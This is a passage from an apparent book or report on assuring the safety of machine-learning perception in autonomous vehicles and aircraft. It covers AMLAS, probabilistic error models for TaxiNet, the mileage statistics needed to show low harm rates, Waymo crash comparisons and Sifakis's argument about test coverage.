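*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for machine-learning components. It divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing the requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At the end of each stage, the developers write down part of the safety argument and its evidence. They can return to an earlier stage if, for instance, verification shows that the model fails in some conditions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, reports that the full method produces 34 items of evidence.

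The first two stages link the hazard to the network. Engineers first specify what the component must do, regardless of its technology. In one of the guidance's examples, when a car is 50 m from a crossing, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The engineers also consider what else could prevent the accident. A backup that does not rely on machine learning can justify a less strict requirement for the network, and so can a human supervisor, although people tend to trust automation too much.

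Next, they restate the requirement in terms of the network's output. An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds, so they require that no box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian.

This can be only one of several requirements, since a network that never draws a box would meet it. The example also gives no reason why 10% is acceptable and 20% is not. The acceptable limit depends on how much room the planner leaves around a pedestrian and how far off the car's estimate of its own position can be. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS requirements are always based on the model's performance and robustness, which are properties of a component. Hawkins and colleagues take the system's safety requirements as an input and state that they assume these are correct, leaving the proof to the safety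 case for the whole system.

AMLAS therefore sets out which questions a team should answer and what evidence it should keep, but the team still needs a way to calculate the numbers. It also focuses mainly on networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment. The agents that flew the XQ-58A learned by trial and error, so only parts of the method, such as the work on requirements and data, would apply to them.

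### Verification, contracts and probabilities

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) sort the methods for connecting a neural network to its system's safety into three groups. Engineers can verify the network itself, specify a contract for it, or model its errors as probabilities.

**Verifying the network** means calculating limits on its output for a whole range of inputs at once. To cover the whole system, engineers start from a range of positions and calculate which pictures the camera could take there, what the network could output, which commands could follow and where the vehicle could go next. They then repeat the calculation from the new positions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a version that uses a learned model in place of the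 camera. It divides the possible positions into cells and marks a whole cell unsafe unless the calculation shows that every position in it is safe. This rejects some safe positions but never accepts an unsafe one, to the extent that the camera model is accurate.

Such verification takes a lot of computation. Watson and colleagues say it generally works only for networks of modest size, while perception networks can have millions or billions of parameters. Another weakness is that it relies on a trained network to represent real-world changes in the input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which also relies on such a network, acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as that network. For example, a proof that the truck stops for everyone in artificial pictures of fog may not hold in real fog.

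A contract states what the rest of the system needs from the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows how to derive one automatically. The analysis first checks the controller and the vehicle assuming perfect perception, which reveals any errors not caused by the network. It then calculates the weakest assumption about the network's output that keeps the system safe, meaning the one that rules out only behaviour that could lead to a violation.

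For the truck at 10 m/s, the weakest assumption is that the network misses a person no more than seven times in a row after they come within 30 m. At 15 m/s, it is that the network never misses a person in the first picture after they come within that distance. These assumptions establish which errors matter, though they do not define what counts as a person. Each is a component goal like those of Black and Koopman, calculated backwards from the safety goal.

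Proving that the network always satisfies the contract would let engineers show, by assume-guarantee reasoning, that the system is safe. That proof would require verifying the network, which is difficult for the reasons above. *Assumption Generation* therefore proposes using the contract to monitor the network in operation and to derive narrower specifications for training and testing it.

Researchers have also built contracts from data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes "perception contracts", which set a range that should contain the perception software's output. Earlier work used them to prove that a car stays in its lane. Researchers use recorded data to check whether the real software stays within the range, so the mathematical proof depends on experimental evidence.

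Watson and colleagues object that if the network breaks a contract, engineers cannot tell from the contract how safe the system is. For example, a network that misses one person in ten in the first picture breaks the truck's contract at 15 m/s. The developers learn that the truck is not provably safe, but not how many accidents to expect.

Engineers can model the errors of the camera and network as probabilities. They treat the two as a closed box and record how often it makes each error in each situation, so the size of the network does not matter. The method needs a large set of labelled data covering every situation in the model. It produces a probability of failure, which is more accurate the more closely the data match the real surroundings.

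### An aircraft on a taxiway

Watson and colleagues applied the probabilistic method to TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. From a picture of the taxiway, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, which the controller uses to steer. In earlier work, researchers had built a single model of the network's errors from all of Boeing's pictures. Watson and colleagues split the pictures into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

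They first divided the aircraft's possible positions into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, and its possible headings into three ranges, which gives 15 states. An aircraft more than 8 m from the centre line or more than 35° off course is in a sixteenth state, the error state. In the model, an aircraft that enters this state cannot leave it.

They then compiled a confusion matrix for each kind of lighting, a table that counts how often the network gave each estimate for each true state of the aircraft. When the aircraft was near the centre line and pointing roughly straight ahead, the network classified its state correctly in 964 of the bright pictures and wrongly estimated a turn to one particular side in 44. In the dark, it was right in 499 pictures and made that same error in 621. The network was less accurate in the dark, and its errors also tended to steer the aircraft the same way.

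Dividing each count by the total for its row gives α(*s*, *y*), the probability of estimate *y* when the true state is *s*. This is all the model needs to know about the network. Write *g*(*y*) for the controller's command after estimate *y*, and *f*(*s*, *u*) for the state that follows when the aircraft is in state *s* and receives command *u*. The probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ in one step is then

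*P*(*s*, *s*′) = sum of α(*s*, *y*) over every estimate *y* for which *f*(*s*, *g*(*y*)) = *s*′

A wrong estimate is harmless here if it leads to the same command as the correct estimate would. The resulting model covers the whole loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft. It is a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

Lighting changes during a journey, so Watson and colleagues built a separate chain for each kind and joined them. They call 20 steps in one kind of lighting a scenario. For each scenario, they calculate a list **b** with the probability of reaching the error state from each starting state, and a table **A** with the probabilities of ending in each of the other states. Two scenarios in succession have the combined failure probabilities

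**b**₁ + **A**₁**b**₂

because the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second, starting from wherever the first one left it.

One of their small examples has two working states. From state 1, a scenario leads to failure with probability 0.2, back to state 1 with probability 0.6, and to state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, the probability of failure is 0.1. The probability that an aircraft starting in state 1 has failed after two scenarios is therefore 0.2 + (0.6 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.34.

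The table gives the highest probability of an error within two scenarios, or 40 steps. Each starting condition holds with a probability of at least 90%, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the rest.

| Lighting | Starts centred and straight | Starts near the centre | Starts at the far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
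| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| One model for all pictures | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

From a good start, the network's rate of heading errors is about five times as high in the dark as in bright light, but the system's probability of failure is about 18 times as high. No accuracy score would have shown this larger increase in failures, because it depends on how the controller responds to the errors. The single model for all pictures makes the system look ten times as dangerous as it is in bright light and much safer than it is in the dark.

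The other case study is a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that navigates with a laser scanner. The scenarios are sections of track, and an error means hitting the edge or taking too long. With perfect perception, the controller can drive any combination of sections safely. With the trained network and a good start, the probability of an error was zero on four straights, 6.9% on four right turns and 33.8% on four left turns. It reached 51.4% on a right turn, two straights and a left turn. That sequence was riskier than four left turns in a row, presumably because of the position in which the car reached its one left turn. Testing each section separately from a good start could easily miss this.

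Developers often cannot know the order of scenarios in advance. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a starting condition from which the vehicle fails any single scenario with a probability of at most ε, and which it meets again after each scenario it survives. After *k* scenarios in any order, the probability of failure is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. For the car on straights, ε is zero, so the bound stays at zero however long the track is. For the aircraft in changing light, they used an ε of 30.6%, which gives a bound of about 67% after three scenarios. The bound is valid but of little use unless each scenario is already very safe.

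Watson and colleagues advise taking the error probabilities "with a grain of salt", because the models greatly simplify the real systems. The comparisons between conditions are more useful than the figures. Based on those comparisons, a developer would avoid flying this aircraft in the dark and would work on the car's left turns.

### Errors that come in runs

The Markov chain draws a new estimate at every step. Watson and colleagues assume that the probability of each estimate depends only on the lighting and the aircraft's current state, so a wrong estimate does not make the next one more likely to be wrong if the state is the same.

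An invented calculation shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway only if the network gets the heading wrong three times in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability for any three estimates is

- in bright light: 0.0875³ ≈ 0.0007, or about 0.07%
- in the dark: 0.4613³ ≈ 0.098, or about 9.8%

If the errors are fully correlated, one wrong estimate means the next two are also wrong. The probability of three wrong estimates in a row in bright light is then 8.75%, about 130 times as high as with independent errors in the same light and nearly as high as with independent errors in the dark. The network's accuracy in bright light is 91.25% whether or not the errors are correlated.

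As with the truck's false alarms, real errors probably lie somewhere in between, since a tyre mark that looks like a centre line can appear in several pictures. Separate models for different conditions help, but only with causes that someone has identified. Darkness, for example, makes errors more likely for as long as it lasts. With a separate model for darkness, the remaining errors should be closer to independent.

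A hazard analysis is one way to find measurable conditions that can cause a hazard. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) traces hazards of a self-parking car, such as failing to detect an object, to these conditions. For a missed object, they include rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun, the curvature of the road and the car's speed.

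Each condition then needs limits, and general-purpose ones may not suit a particular vehicle. Under the general-purpose limits, the densest grade of fog covers every visibility below 60 m. A single error rate for that grade would hide the difference between detecting people at 30 m and at 20 m, which determines whether the truck has to slow down.

### From missed frames to crashes

A safety case for a car might state how many crashes the car will have per million miles. The evidence for its detector might be that it finds traffic lights in 87% of the pictures that contain them. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO, observe that earlier safety cases contained both kinds of claim but no argument connecting them. They set out to supply that argument.

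They build it from what they call hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation in which a wrong move would cause a crash with the sequences of perception errors that would cause the wrong move. The probability of a crash through one pattern is the product of three probabilities:

*P*(situation) × *P*(errors, given the situation) × *P*(crash, given both)

The total risk from perception is the sum of the risks from all identified patterns, plus a residual for patterns that nobody has identified. The residual resembles Black and Koopman's *X*, except that Salay and colleagues want to quantify it. They suggest basing it on a list of situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States, which leaves 0.6%. As they acknowledge, this assumes that machines crash in the same situations as people. The Cruise accident is a reason to doubt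 that assumption, because few human drivers would pull over with someone trapped under the car.

The worked example is a car limited to 40 km/h that approaches a stopped car. Its detector processes ten laser scans, called frames, per second. Physical analysis and simulation showed that a braking gap of 0.48 s, or five frames, is enough to cause a crash if it comes at the worst moment. But another program, the tracker, keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames out of about 55 in the longest approach.

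AMLAS calls for this kind of requirement but does not calculate it. The requirement is derived from the brakes, the speed limit and the tracker, so a change to any of them would change it. It also determines which errors to count in a test. A standard score penalises every error in the scene, whereas Salay and colleagues count only the frames in which the detector misses the car directly ahead.

They had 1,479 suitable frames of ordinary scenes and 67 of crowded ones, with more than ten objects within 40 m.

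| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with the car ahead missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit, allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Limit on the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.001% | 0.2% |

When each kind of scene is weighted by how common it is, the probability of a dangerous sequence is at most about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 m and, to be cautious, that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash. They express the result as a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which allows one crash in about 5,000 km of driving from this pattern alone.

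Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the total, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them, because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. The easiest way to improve this safety argument would therefore be to collect more pictures of crowded streets, without changing the network. Developers can also retrain the network without rebuilding the argument, since only the measured error rates at the bottom need updating.

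The weak point is again the assumption that misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues consider appropriate for typical cars. For an unusual car, they say, one miss probably means that the detector will miss it in every frame. If all misses were of this kind, the limit would rise about 700-fold, from 1 in 10,000 approaches to about 7 in 100. The actual figure depends on how many of the missed cars were unusual, which the average miss rate does not show. Salay and colleagues propose separate calculations for typical and unusual cars, but a team would first have to find out which cars are unusual for its detector.

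### Whether the numbers hold outside the data

Even if the surroundings stay the same, a measured error rate is only an estimate from a limited number of pictures. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, tested how much this matters for an emergency brake in a driving simulator. They drove a simulated car towards a stationary one 500 times to record how often a standard detector found the stationary car at each distance, which gave 181,000 data points. In another 500 runs, the emergency brake controlled the car, which started 50 m away at 20 m/s and crashed in 330 of the runs.

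An earlier kind of model treated the measured detection rates as exact. In this experiment, its range for the probability of stopping safely never included the true value. Cleaveland and colleagues instead gave each band of distances a range of detection rates. They allowed for sampling error, then widened the range because a detector does not perform equally well at both ends of a band. The resulting predictions included the true value for every band width they tried.

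The predicted range can become too broad to be of much use, because narrow bands contain few data points, which makes the sampling error large, while wide bands need more widening. The model also treats successive detections at a given distance as independent. The experiment did not reveal a problem with this assumption, but the obstacle was always the same red Toyota Prius, so there were no unusual cars for the detector to miss repeatedly.

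A change in the surroundings is more serious. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) separates two kinds of change. In a control-based shift, the system spends its time in different states from those in the data, perhaps because a new controller keeps the truck closer to the verge. Engineers can protect against this by measuring error rates separately for each state, as Watson and colleagues did. In a deployment shift, the error rates within each state change, perhaps because the new depot has different street lamps, and no way of organising the old data fully protects against that.

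Methods with strong statistical guarantees have the same limit. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the network's error without assuming how the errors are distributed. If engineers have recorded 99 errors and a new one arrives, and every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, the new error has a 1% chance of being the largest. The largest recorded error therefore bounds the new one with 99% probability. That guarantee no longer holds if the first 99 errors come from clear days and the new one comes from fog, because the orderings are then not equally likely.

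*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of the assumptions behind such guarantees, treats "no distribution shift" as a claim about the world that tests can prove false. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) present a procedure for testing this claim in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They report that nobody had investigated how earlier probabilistic models and perception contracts perform when visual conditions change.

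Their procedure starts with a model that gives a range for each error rate, much like the model of Cleaveland and colleagues. The engineers then collect new data where they want to use the system and calculate how confident they can be that the error rates there lie within the model's ranges. The final guarantee gives both the probability that the system is safe if the model is valid and the confidence that the model is valid in that place.

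In one simulation, a vehicle had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. In four sets of runs under the original conditions, the vehicle always succeeded, and confidence in the model was between 65% and 78%. In ten other sets, Peper and colleagues added a constant error to the estimates. The success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and confidence in the model fell to zero in all ten.

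The procedure detected every large shift, but large shifts are the easiest to detect. Peper and colleagues left out smaller ones because they could not establish whether these still fitted the model. A system close to fielding would be far more likely to see a small change, such as a rise in the failure rate from one trip in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and detecting that would take a great deal of data. The confidence figure is also a median over all the states, so the model could be wrong in nearly half of them without changing the figure much. The test problems were small, with 576 states in the simulation above and 1,008 in a second one, and Peper and colleagues name poor scaling as the method's most obvious limitation.

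A team with enough labelled pictures of fog to run this check could also use them to build a separate model for fog, as Watson and colleagues did for the dark. The check is more useful for conditions the team believes it has already covered, such as a second depot where the road looks much like the one at the first.

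## Testing the parts and the whole before fielding

A model that fits the road well can still be wrong about the truck, so the developers also have to test the truck itself. The trace from losses to component goals gives them their list of tests. Each goal is a claim that might be false, and a test is worth running only if it could show that the claim is false.

| Claim | Test | Result that refutes it |
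|---|---|---|
| The brakes reach 5 m/s² within 0.2 s of the command (component goal) | Command full braking on a dry track, with the truck loaded | Slowing starts later or is weaker |
| The perception program reports a person within 0.2 s (component goal) | Play it recorded pictures on the truck's own computer, with all the other programs running | Any report takes longer |
| Slowing starts within 0.5 s of the first detection (interaction) | Connect camera, planner and brakes, and reveal a dummy | The total exceeds 0.5 s, even if each part meets its own limit |
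| The truck keeps braking for a person who leaves the picture (interaction) | Brake hard for a dummy that drops out of view when the nose dips | The brakes release before the truck stops |
| The truck can stop within the distance it sees (safety goal) | Drive at 15 m/s and reveal a dummy 30 m ahead | The truck hits the dummy |
| The truck slows down for fog even when it is late (conflict between goals) | Simulate a trip with more than 5.6 km of fog | The truck exceeds 11.9 m/s in the fog |

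A test can be worthless if it is run under the wrong conditions. Suppose the team runs the fifth test at 10 m/s to avoid damaging the dummy. At that speed, the truck can still stop in time after seven missed pictures, so it would pass even if its planner waited for eight detections in a row. At 15 m/s, any delay beyond half a second ends in a collision.

### Cheap tests and accurate tests

No team can run all its tests on a real truck. The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, traffic, adversaries and teammates among the factors that affect an autonomous system, and estimates that their combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Simulators can run huge numbers of cases only by simplifying them. Live exercises simplify very little, but they are slow and expensive and cover few cases.

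The guidebook recommends alternating between cheap tests and accurate ones. Testers start with a large batch of cheap tests on one component. The results show where the component nearly always succeeds, where it nearly always fails, and where the outcome is uncertain. Testers learn little from repeating the clear cases, so they use the accurate tests on the uncertain ones. If the accurate tests match the earlier results, they add components or widen the operating conditions and begin another cycle.

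For the truck, a batch of simulations might vary speed, visibility, grip and the person's position. On a dry road with 30 m of visibility, the simulator predicts that the truck stops in time at any speed up to 15 m/s. The truck would almost certainly pass a live test at 8 m/s and fail one at 20 m/s, so the team tests it on a track at around 15 m/s, where the result is less certain.

Suppose it stops in 33 m instead of the predicted 30. According to the guidebook, such a mismatch usually points to a flaw in the models or assumptions behind the large batch. The testers should find the flaw, repair the model and rerun the batch, because every earlier prediction the flaw affected is in doubt.

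One live test may not reveal which assumption is wrong. A delay of 0.7 s instead of 0.5 s gives a stopping distance of 10.5 + 22.5 = 33 m, and braking at only 4.4 m/s² gives 7.5 + 25.5 = 33 m. A second test at 10 m/s could distinguish them, since the truck would need 17 m to stop with the slow computer and about 16.3 m with the weak brakes. Recording when the truck starts to slow would be easier still. With either correction, the simulator gives a highest safe speed of about 14.2 m/s, at which the trip takes 845 seconds instead of 800.

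The guidebook recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as their averages. If simulated stops all fall within a few centimetres of 30 m while live stops range from 27 to 33 m, the averages can match even though the real truck hits the dummy about half the time.

Simulators are particularly weak at reproducing timing. Engineers may have optimised the decision software to run only at normal speed, and the guidebook warns that speeding it up can reduce realism. A simulator that pauses the world while the planner computes cannot show what happens when a busy processor adds a 0.2 s delay. Testers can find this out by running the software in real time on the truck's own computer, but they then lose the speed that made the large batch possible.

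The guidebook also advises using government-owned simulators, so that the evaluation does not depend on the developer's goals, and running the exact software that will go into the machine. It treats simulation as a complement to live tests, not a replacement.

### From one component to the whole truck

The testers widen the scope in each cycle. They might start with the camera and the program that detects people, go on to everything the truck uses to perceive its surroundings, and then test the complete truck and groups of trucks. Starting small makes sense because the truck can interact with the world in too many ways for anyone to test the complete system in all of them.

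The guidebook calls integration testing, in which testers join components and run them together, "necessary but not sufficient". It is necessary because some faults appear only when the parts are connected. The truck's planner and perception program each met their limits, but the 0.4 s wait occurred between them. Testers would have found this delay in an afternoon by running the two together on a bench.

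A single test is not sufficient because it can reveal only the interactions that its set-up contains. On a bench, the camera sits on a stand, so it doesn't tilt as it would when the truck's nose dips. On the track, the nose dips, but the fog, the deadline and the remote operator who is also looking after nine other trucks may all be missing. The guidebook calls for tests at several levels of integration because some unintended effects may arise only in complex, real surroundings.

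This is hard to reconcile with the advice to drop the clear cases early. Tests of the camera alone might show that it nearly always finds a person 10 m away in good light, and the team would then stop testing that case. But the truck's nose dips when it brakes hard for a nearby person. A case that is easy for one component can be hard for the whole system, and under an efficient test plan the team will already have dropped it. Testing a random sample of the dropped cases on the complete truck is a sensible precaution.

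### What operational tests add

After the developer's tests, the US armed forces run operational tests, in which independent testers try the system under realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out how to run these tests on systems with learned components.

The testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data or the developers' own test data. Otherwise a developer can, deliberately or not, adjust the network until it does well on the test, and the score no longer predicts how the network does elsewhere. The set must also include both familiar and unfamiliar cases. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and checking whether the test data contain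 the combinations of features that occur in real use. For example, the truck's pictures may include many of fog and many of people in dark clothes, but none of someone in dark clothes in fog.

The manual requires testers to evaluate the network together with the other components, the people and the complete system, not just on its own, and to work out what its errors lead to. They must also check the installed version, because engineers often compress a network to fit a vehicle's computer, which can change its behaviour. They must record any unexpected behaviour, including behaviour that nobody programmed and that emerges from interactions.

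The manual's tests also check whether the user can predict what the machine will do and recognise when it is doing something unexpected. An operational test of this kind might have exposed the problem with the carrier aircraft whose operator expected it to land just before it aborted.

Testing continues after fielding. Programme managers must define in advance which changes, such as an update, a new sensor or a gradual shift in the data the system receives, will trigger new tests. This matters because users change how they use equipment. The guidebook gives the example of a laser-guided bomb built for static targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. An autonomous machine has no crew to judge whether it can handle a new use.

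The manual focuses on networks that learn from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until procedures for them mature, so it does not cover the reinforcement learning agents that flew the XQ-58A.

### Three million kilometres

A tester might prefer to skip the models and drive the truck until everyone is satisfied. Statistics show how long that would take.

Suppose harmful events happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per kilometre. The probability of getting through one kilometre without an event is about 1 − *r*, so the probability of getting through *n* kilometres is about

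(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*rn*)

The team wants to be able to say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below *r*. That requires a test so long that a truck with a rate of *r* or worse would get through it without an event at most 5% of the time:

e^(−*rn*) ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

If the stakeholders will accept at most one harmful event per million kilometres, the trucks have to drive a total of 3 million km without one. At 12 km per trip, this is 250,000 trips. Ten trucks each making 20 trips a day would need 1,250 days, or about 3.4 years.

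A truck that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail this test. One with half the permitted rate of harmful events has a 22% chance of passing, and even one ten times as safe as required has only a 74% chance. If a single harmful event occurred, the team would need to drive about 4.7 million km in total to reach the same conclusion, which would take 5.4 years.

The calculation also assumes that test conditions resemble those in use. If 1% of the test distance is in fog, a test with no events includes only 30,000 km of foggy driving. By the same rule, the rate in fog could still be as high as one event per 10,000 km, a hundred times the permitted average, so a depot in a foggy valley could not rely on the result.

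### After a software update

Strictly, test distance counts only for the version of the truck that drove it, so the developers must start again from zero whenever they change the software. With an update every 30 days, the ten trucks cover 72,000 km between versions. Even if no event occurs in that distance, the result supports a limit of only one event per 24,000 km. The team could test this way for decades without establishing the rate it needs.

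Nobody works this strictly, and component evidence is one reason they don't have to. The trace shows which claims depend on a changed part. If the developers replace the brake controller, they have to repeat the tests of the brakes, the total delay and the stop. The perception program still reports people as fast as before, provided partitioning keeps the two programs from disturbing each other. The effects of retraining a network are harder to contain. The 2024 manual warns that training on the same data several times can produce different models, so a network retrained to recognise people in fog might do worse in sunshine.

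Component evidence can also reduce the amount of testing needed, by the method that Salay and colleagues used for missed frames. If someone steps out at the limit of the truck's sight once every 1,000 km, the truck must fail in at most one in 1,000 such encounters to have at most one harmful event per million kilometres. By the same rule as before, 3,000 staged encounters without a failure are enough to show this. At 50 encounters a day, the testing would take 60 days instead of 3.4 years.

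That saving is smaller than it looks. The limit of one event per million kilometres covers every hazard, including running off the road. If collisions with people may account for only a tenth of that limit, the team needs 30,000 encounters, which take 600 days. Someone also has to justify the figure of one encounter per 1,000 km, and a dummy on a rail may be easier to detect than a person. Most importantly, the staged tests provide no evidence about hazards missing from the list. A truck that passed all of them might still stop on a railway crossing. Driving on real roads can reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of, if it occurs often enough.

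Testers can also shorten the test by counting some of the distance driven by earlier versions. The guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine what the testers already believe with new data. In the simplest case, the prior belief can be treated as a number of kilometres driven without a harmful event, and the new test is shortened by that number. If the old version drove 3 million km without a harmful event and the team counts half of that towards the new version, the new version needs to drive only another 1.5 million km. Counting half is a judgement about how much the update changed, and the team needs good evidence about components and interactions to defend it.

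The guidebook also allows weaker evidence when a validated runtime monitor can override the software, because testers can then focus on showing that the system stays within set limits.

### The case for mileage

Robotaxi companies have driven far more than 3 million km. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. It compares its crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. By its count, its cars were in about 182 crashes that injured someone, where human drivers would have been in about 1,023. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 3 and 58.

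Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but an independent study found a similar pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The table compares the resulting rates, as given by the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, with Waymo's own.

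| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's count) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury (Waymo's count) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any airbag deployed (Waymo's count) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Reportable to the police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

These crash figures are strong evidence of a kind that no component test can supply. They include crashes whatever the cause, so they reflect interactions that no engineer foresaw, mistakes by remote staff and the behaviour of other drivers. Nobody had to list the hazards first or build a simulator. The raw data are public, so other researchers can check the counts.

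A developer deciding whether to field a new machine does not yet have such a record, however. Waymo collected almost all of these miles after it had fielded its cars. It decides whether a new version is safe enough before each release, using a separate safety case rather than these totals. The totals also combine many software versions, which is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole service but does not show how safe the latest version is. Even at this scale, Waymo considers the distance too short for a statistical conclusion about deaths alone.

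*Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, found that Waymo's rate of reportable crashes relative to human drivers varied by city. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study states that its results apply only to the vehicles it covered. IIHS could not calculate rates for Cruise or Zoox because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

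Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where videos in spring 2026 showed its cars driving into construction zones. The company recalled its software and updated it over six weeks, and its cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. In November, California ordered the cars off freeways after further incidents in construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. The state called them an "imminent hazard", according to the headline of KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had not established how the cars would behave in construction zones at freeway speed.

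### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, the computer scientist who divides a machine's goals into critical and best-effort ones, thinks the industry lacks something more basic than mileage. He explained why in an October 2026 interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("In conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis") (肖, 2026).

Some American companies claim 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, which Sifakis considers meaningless as evidence of safety. He argues that a simulated mile counts only if someone has established how it relates to a real one and has stated the weather, the road and the vehicle's configuration. This is hard to dispute, because a company could quickly simulate a billion miles of empty road, and the 3/*r* rule applies only if dangers occur as often in the test as in real use.

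He also argues that engineers need a coverage criterion, a rule for deciding whether their tests have covered every kind of dangerous situation. He says conventional software has a mature theory of coverage but autonomous vehicles have none, so there is no scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe. A car performs about 15 kinds of manoeuvre. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they must then verify the combinations, which is harder. There are 225 ordered pairs and more than 750,000 sequences of five, without counting variations in weather or other traffic.

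Partial criteria do exist. The 2024 manual mentions combinatorial testing, which systematically covers interactions between conditions. Suppose the truck's testers identify ten conditions, such as light, grip and load, with four levels each. Testing every combination would take more than a million tests, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of levels at least once. Those tests would find a failure that needs darkness and a heavy load, but they could miss one that also needs a wet road, or one that depends on a condition the testers didn't think of.

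Sifakis seems too generous to conventional software. Its coverage measures mostly record which parts of a program have run, and the Department of Defense warns that this does not necessarily show whether the tests are adequate for the whole system. On the Mars lander, a test could have run the line that shut off the engines, and that line would have counted as covered.

A better defence of mileage testing is that a random sample needs no coverage criterion. A pollster can estimate how people will vote without listing everything that might sway them. Similarly, if the truck drives 3 million km in the conditions in which it will later be used, it will encounter dangerous situations in their natural proportions, whether or not anyone has identified them. This argument holds for estimating the average rate of harm, provided the system and its surroundings don't change. Waymo's figures on city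 streets are a good example.

The sample cannot establish what will happen when conditions change, such as on a freeway, in a new city or after an update, and it provides little evidence about rare events that affect the whole system at once. For those, a developer needs an argument that the tests have covered what matters, and Sifakis is right that nobody has a general way to make one. The developer should therefore field the truck only in conditions much like those of its tests, and treat each extension as a new claim.

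Sifakis has his own interest in the field, since in June he became chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. The work is starting with a research project on picking up and setting down passengers, which divides the task into parts that engineers can check separately. This is a sensible way to begin, but they will still have to check the difficult combinations of those parts.

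### The power cut in San Francisco

Measuring safety by crashes per mile treats a fleet as a collection of separate cars, but its cars can fail together. Waymo's did on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law expects human drivers to do. In uncertain cases, it waits and sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go. The signals started to fail around noon, and by the company's account its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above normal, and the staff could not keep up. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. The company then suspended its service and brought the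 cars back to their depots in waves.

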